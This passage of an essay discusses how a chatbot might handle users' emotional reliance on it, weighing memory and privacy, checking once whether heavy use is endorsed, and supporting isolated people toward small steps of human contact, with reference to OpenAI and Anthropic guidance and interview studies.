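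OpenAI's new guidance on context covers part of this problem. Mowshowitz summarises it as adjusting to a user's history without overgeneralising or revealing private information, and using memories silently or naturally where possible. Silent use would be difficult here, because naming a pattern over four nights shows that the AI remembers them. A company could better protect privacy by asking permission first, storing only a topic and a count, and deleting both after a few weeks. Users who refuse could keep their own tally. Adam's Law will turn memory off by default for under-18s, which will make it harder for a chatbot to detect that a teenager is stuck.

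Even with a perfect record, the AI could misread a deliberate choice. An adult who sleeps well and doesn't want to go out more may spend two hours with it every evening because he enjoys the conversation. By Anthropic's standard, that reliance is acceptable if he would endorse it on reflection. The AI could ask him once, at a calm moment, whether he is happy with how much they talk, and then accept his answer. If it asked every night, it would replace his judgement with its own, which OpenAI warns against.

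His answer is not conclusive, because a product can shape what its users want, as the trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests. The AI has more reason to ask again if he says he can't stop, or shows other signs of dependence, than if he merely talks for many hours.

People with no other support are the hardest case. Vecchione and colleagues' interviewees included a remote worker who used Claude as a "pseudo friend" and people who had lost both their therapist and their friends when they moved. One interviewee wanted a person to talk to but had only a bot. Another knew that loved ones would never see them as a burden but still didn't want to be one. Telling these people to call a friend could remind them of what they lack.

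When people have no other support, the AI should keep offering company but stop reinforcing the pattern that keeps them coming back. It can suggest undemanding contact with others, such as a weekly class or an online group for people with the same condition, and help with the first message. If the suggestion fails, it can help them work out why and try a smaller step. It should not lengthen the gaps between conversations until they have other support.
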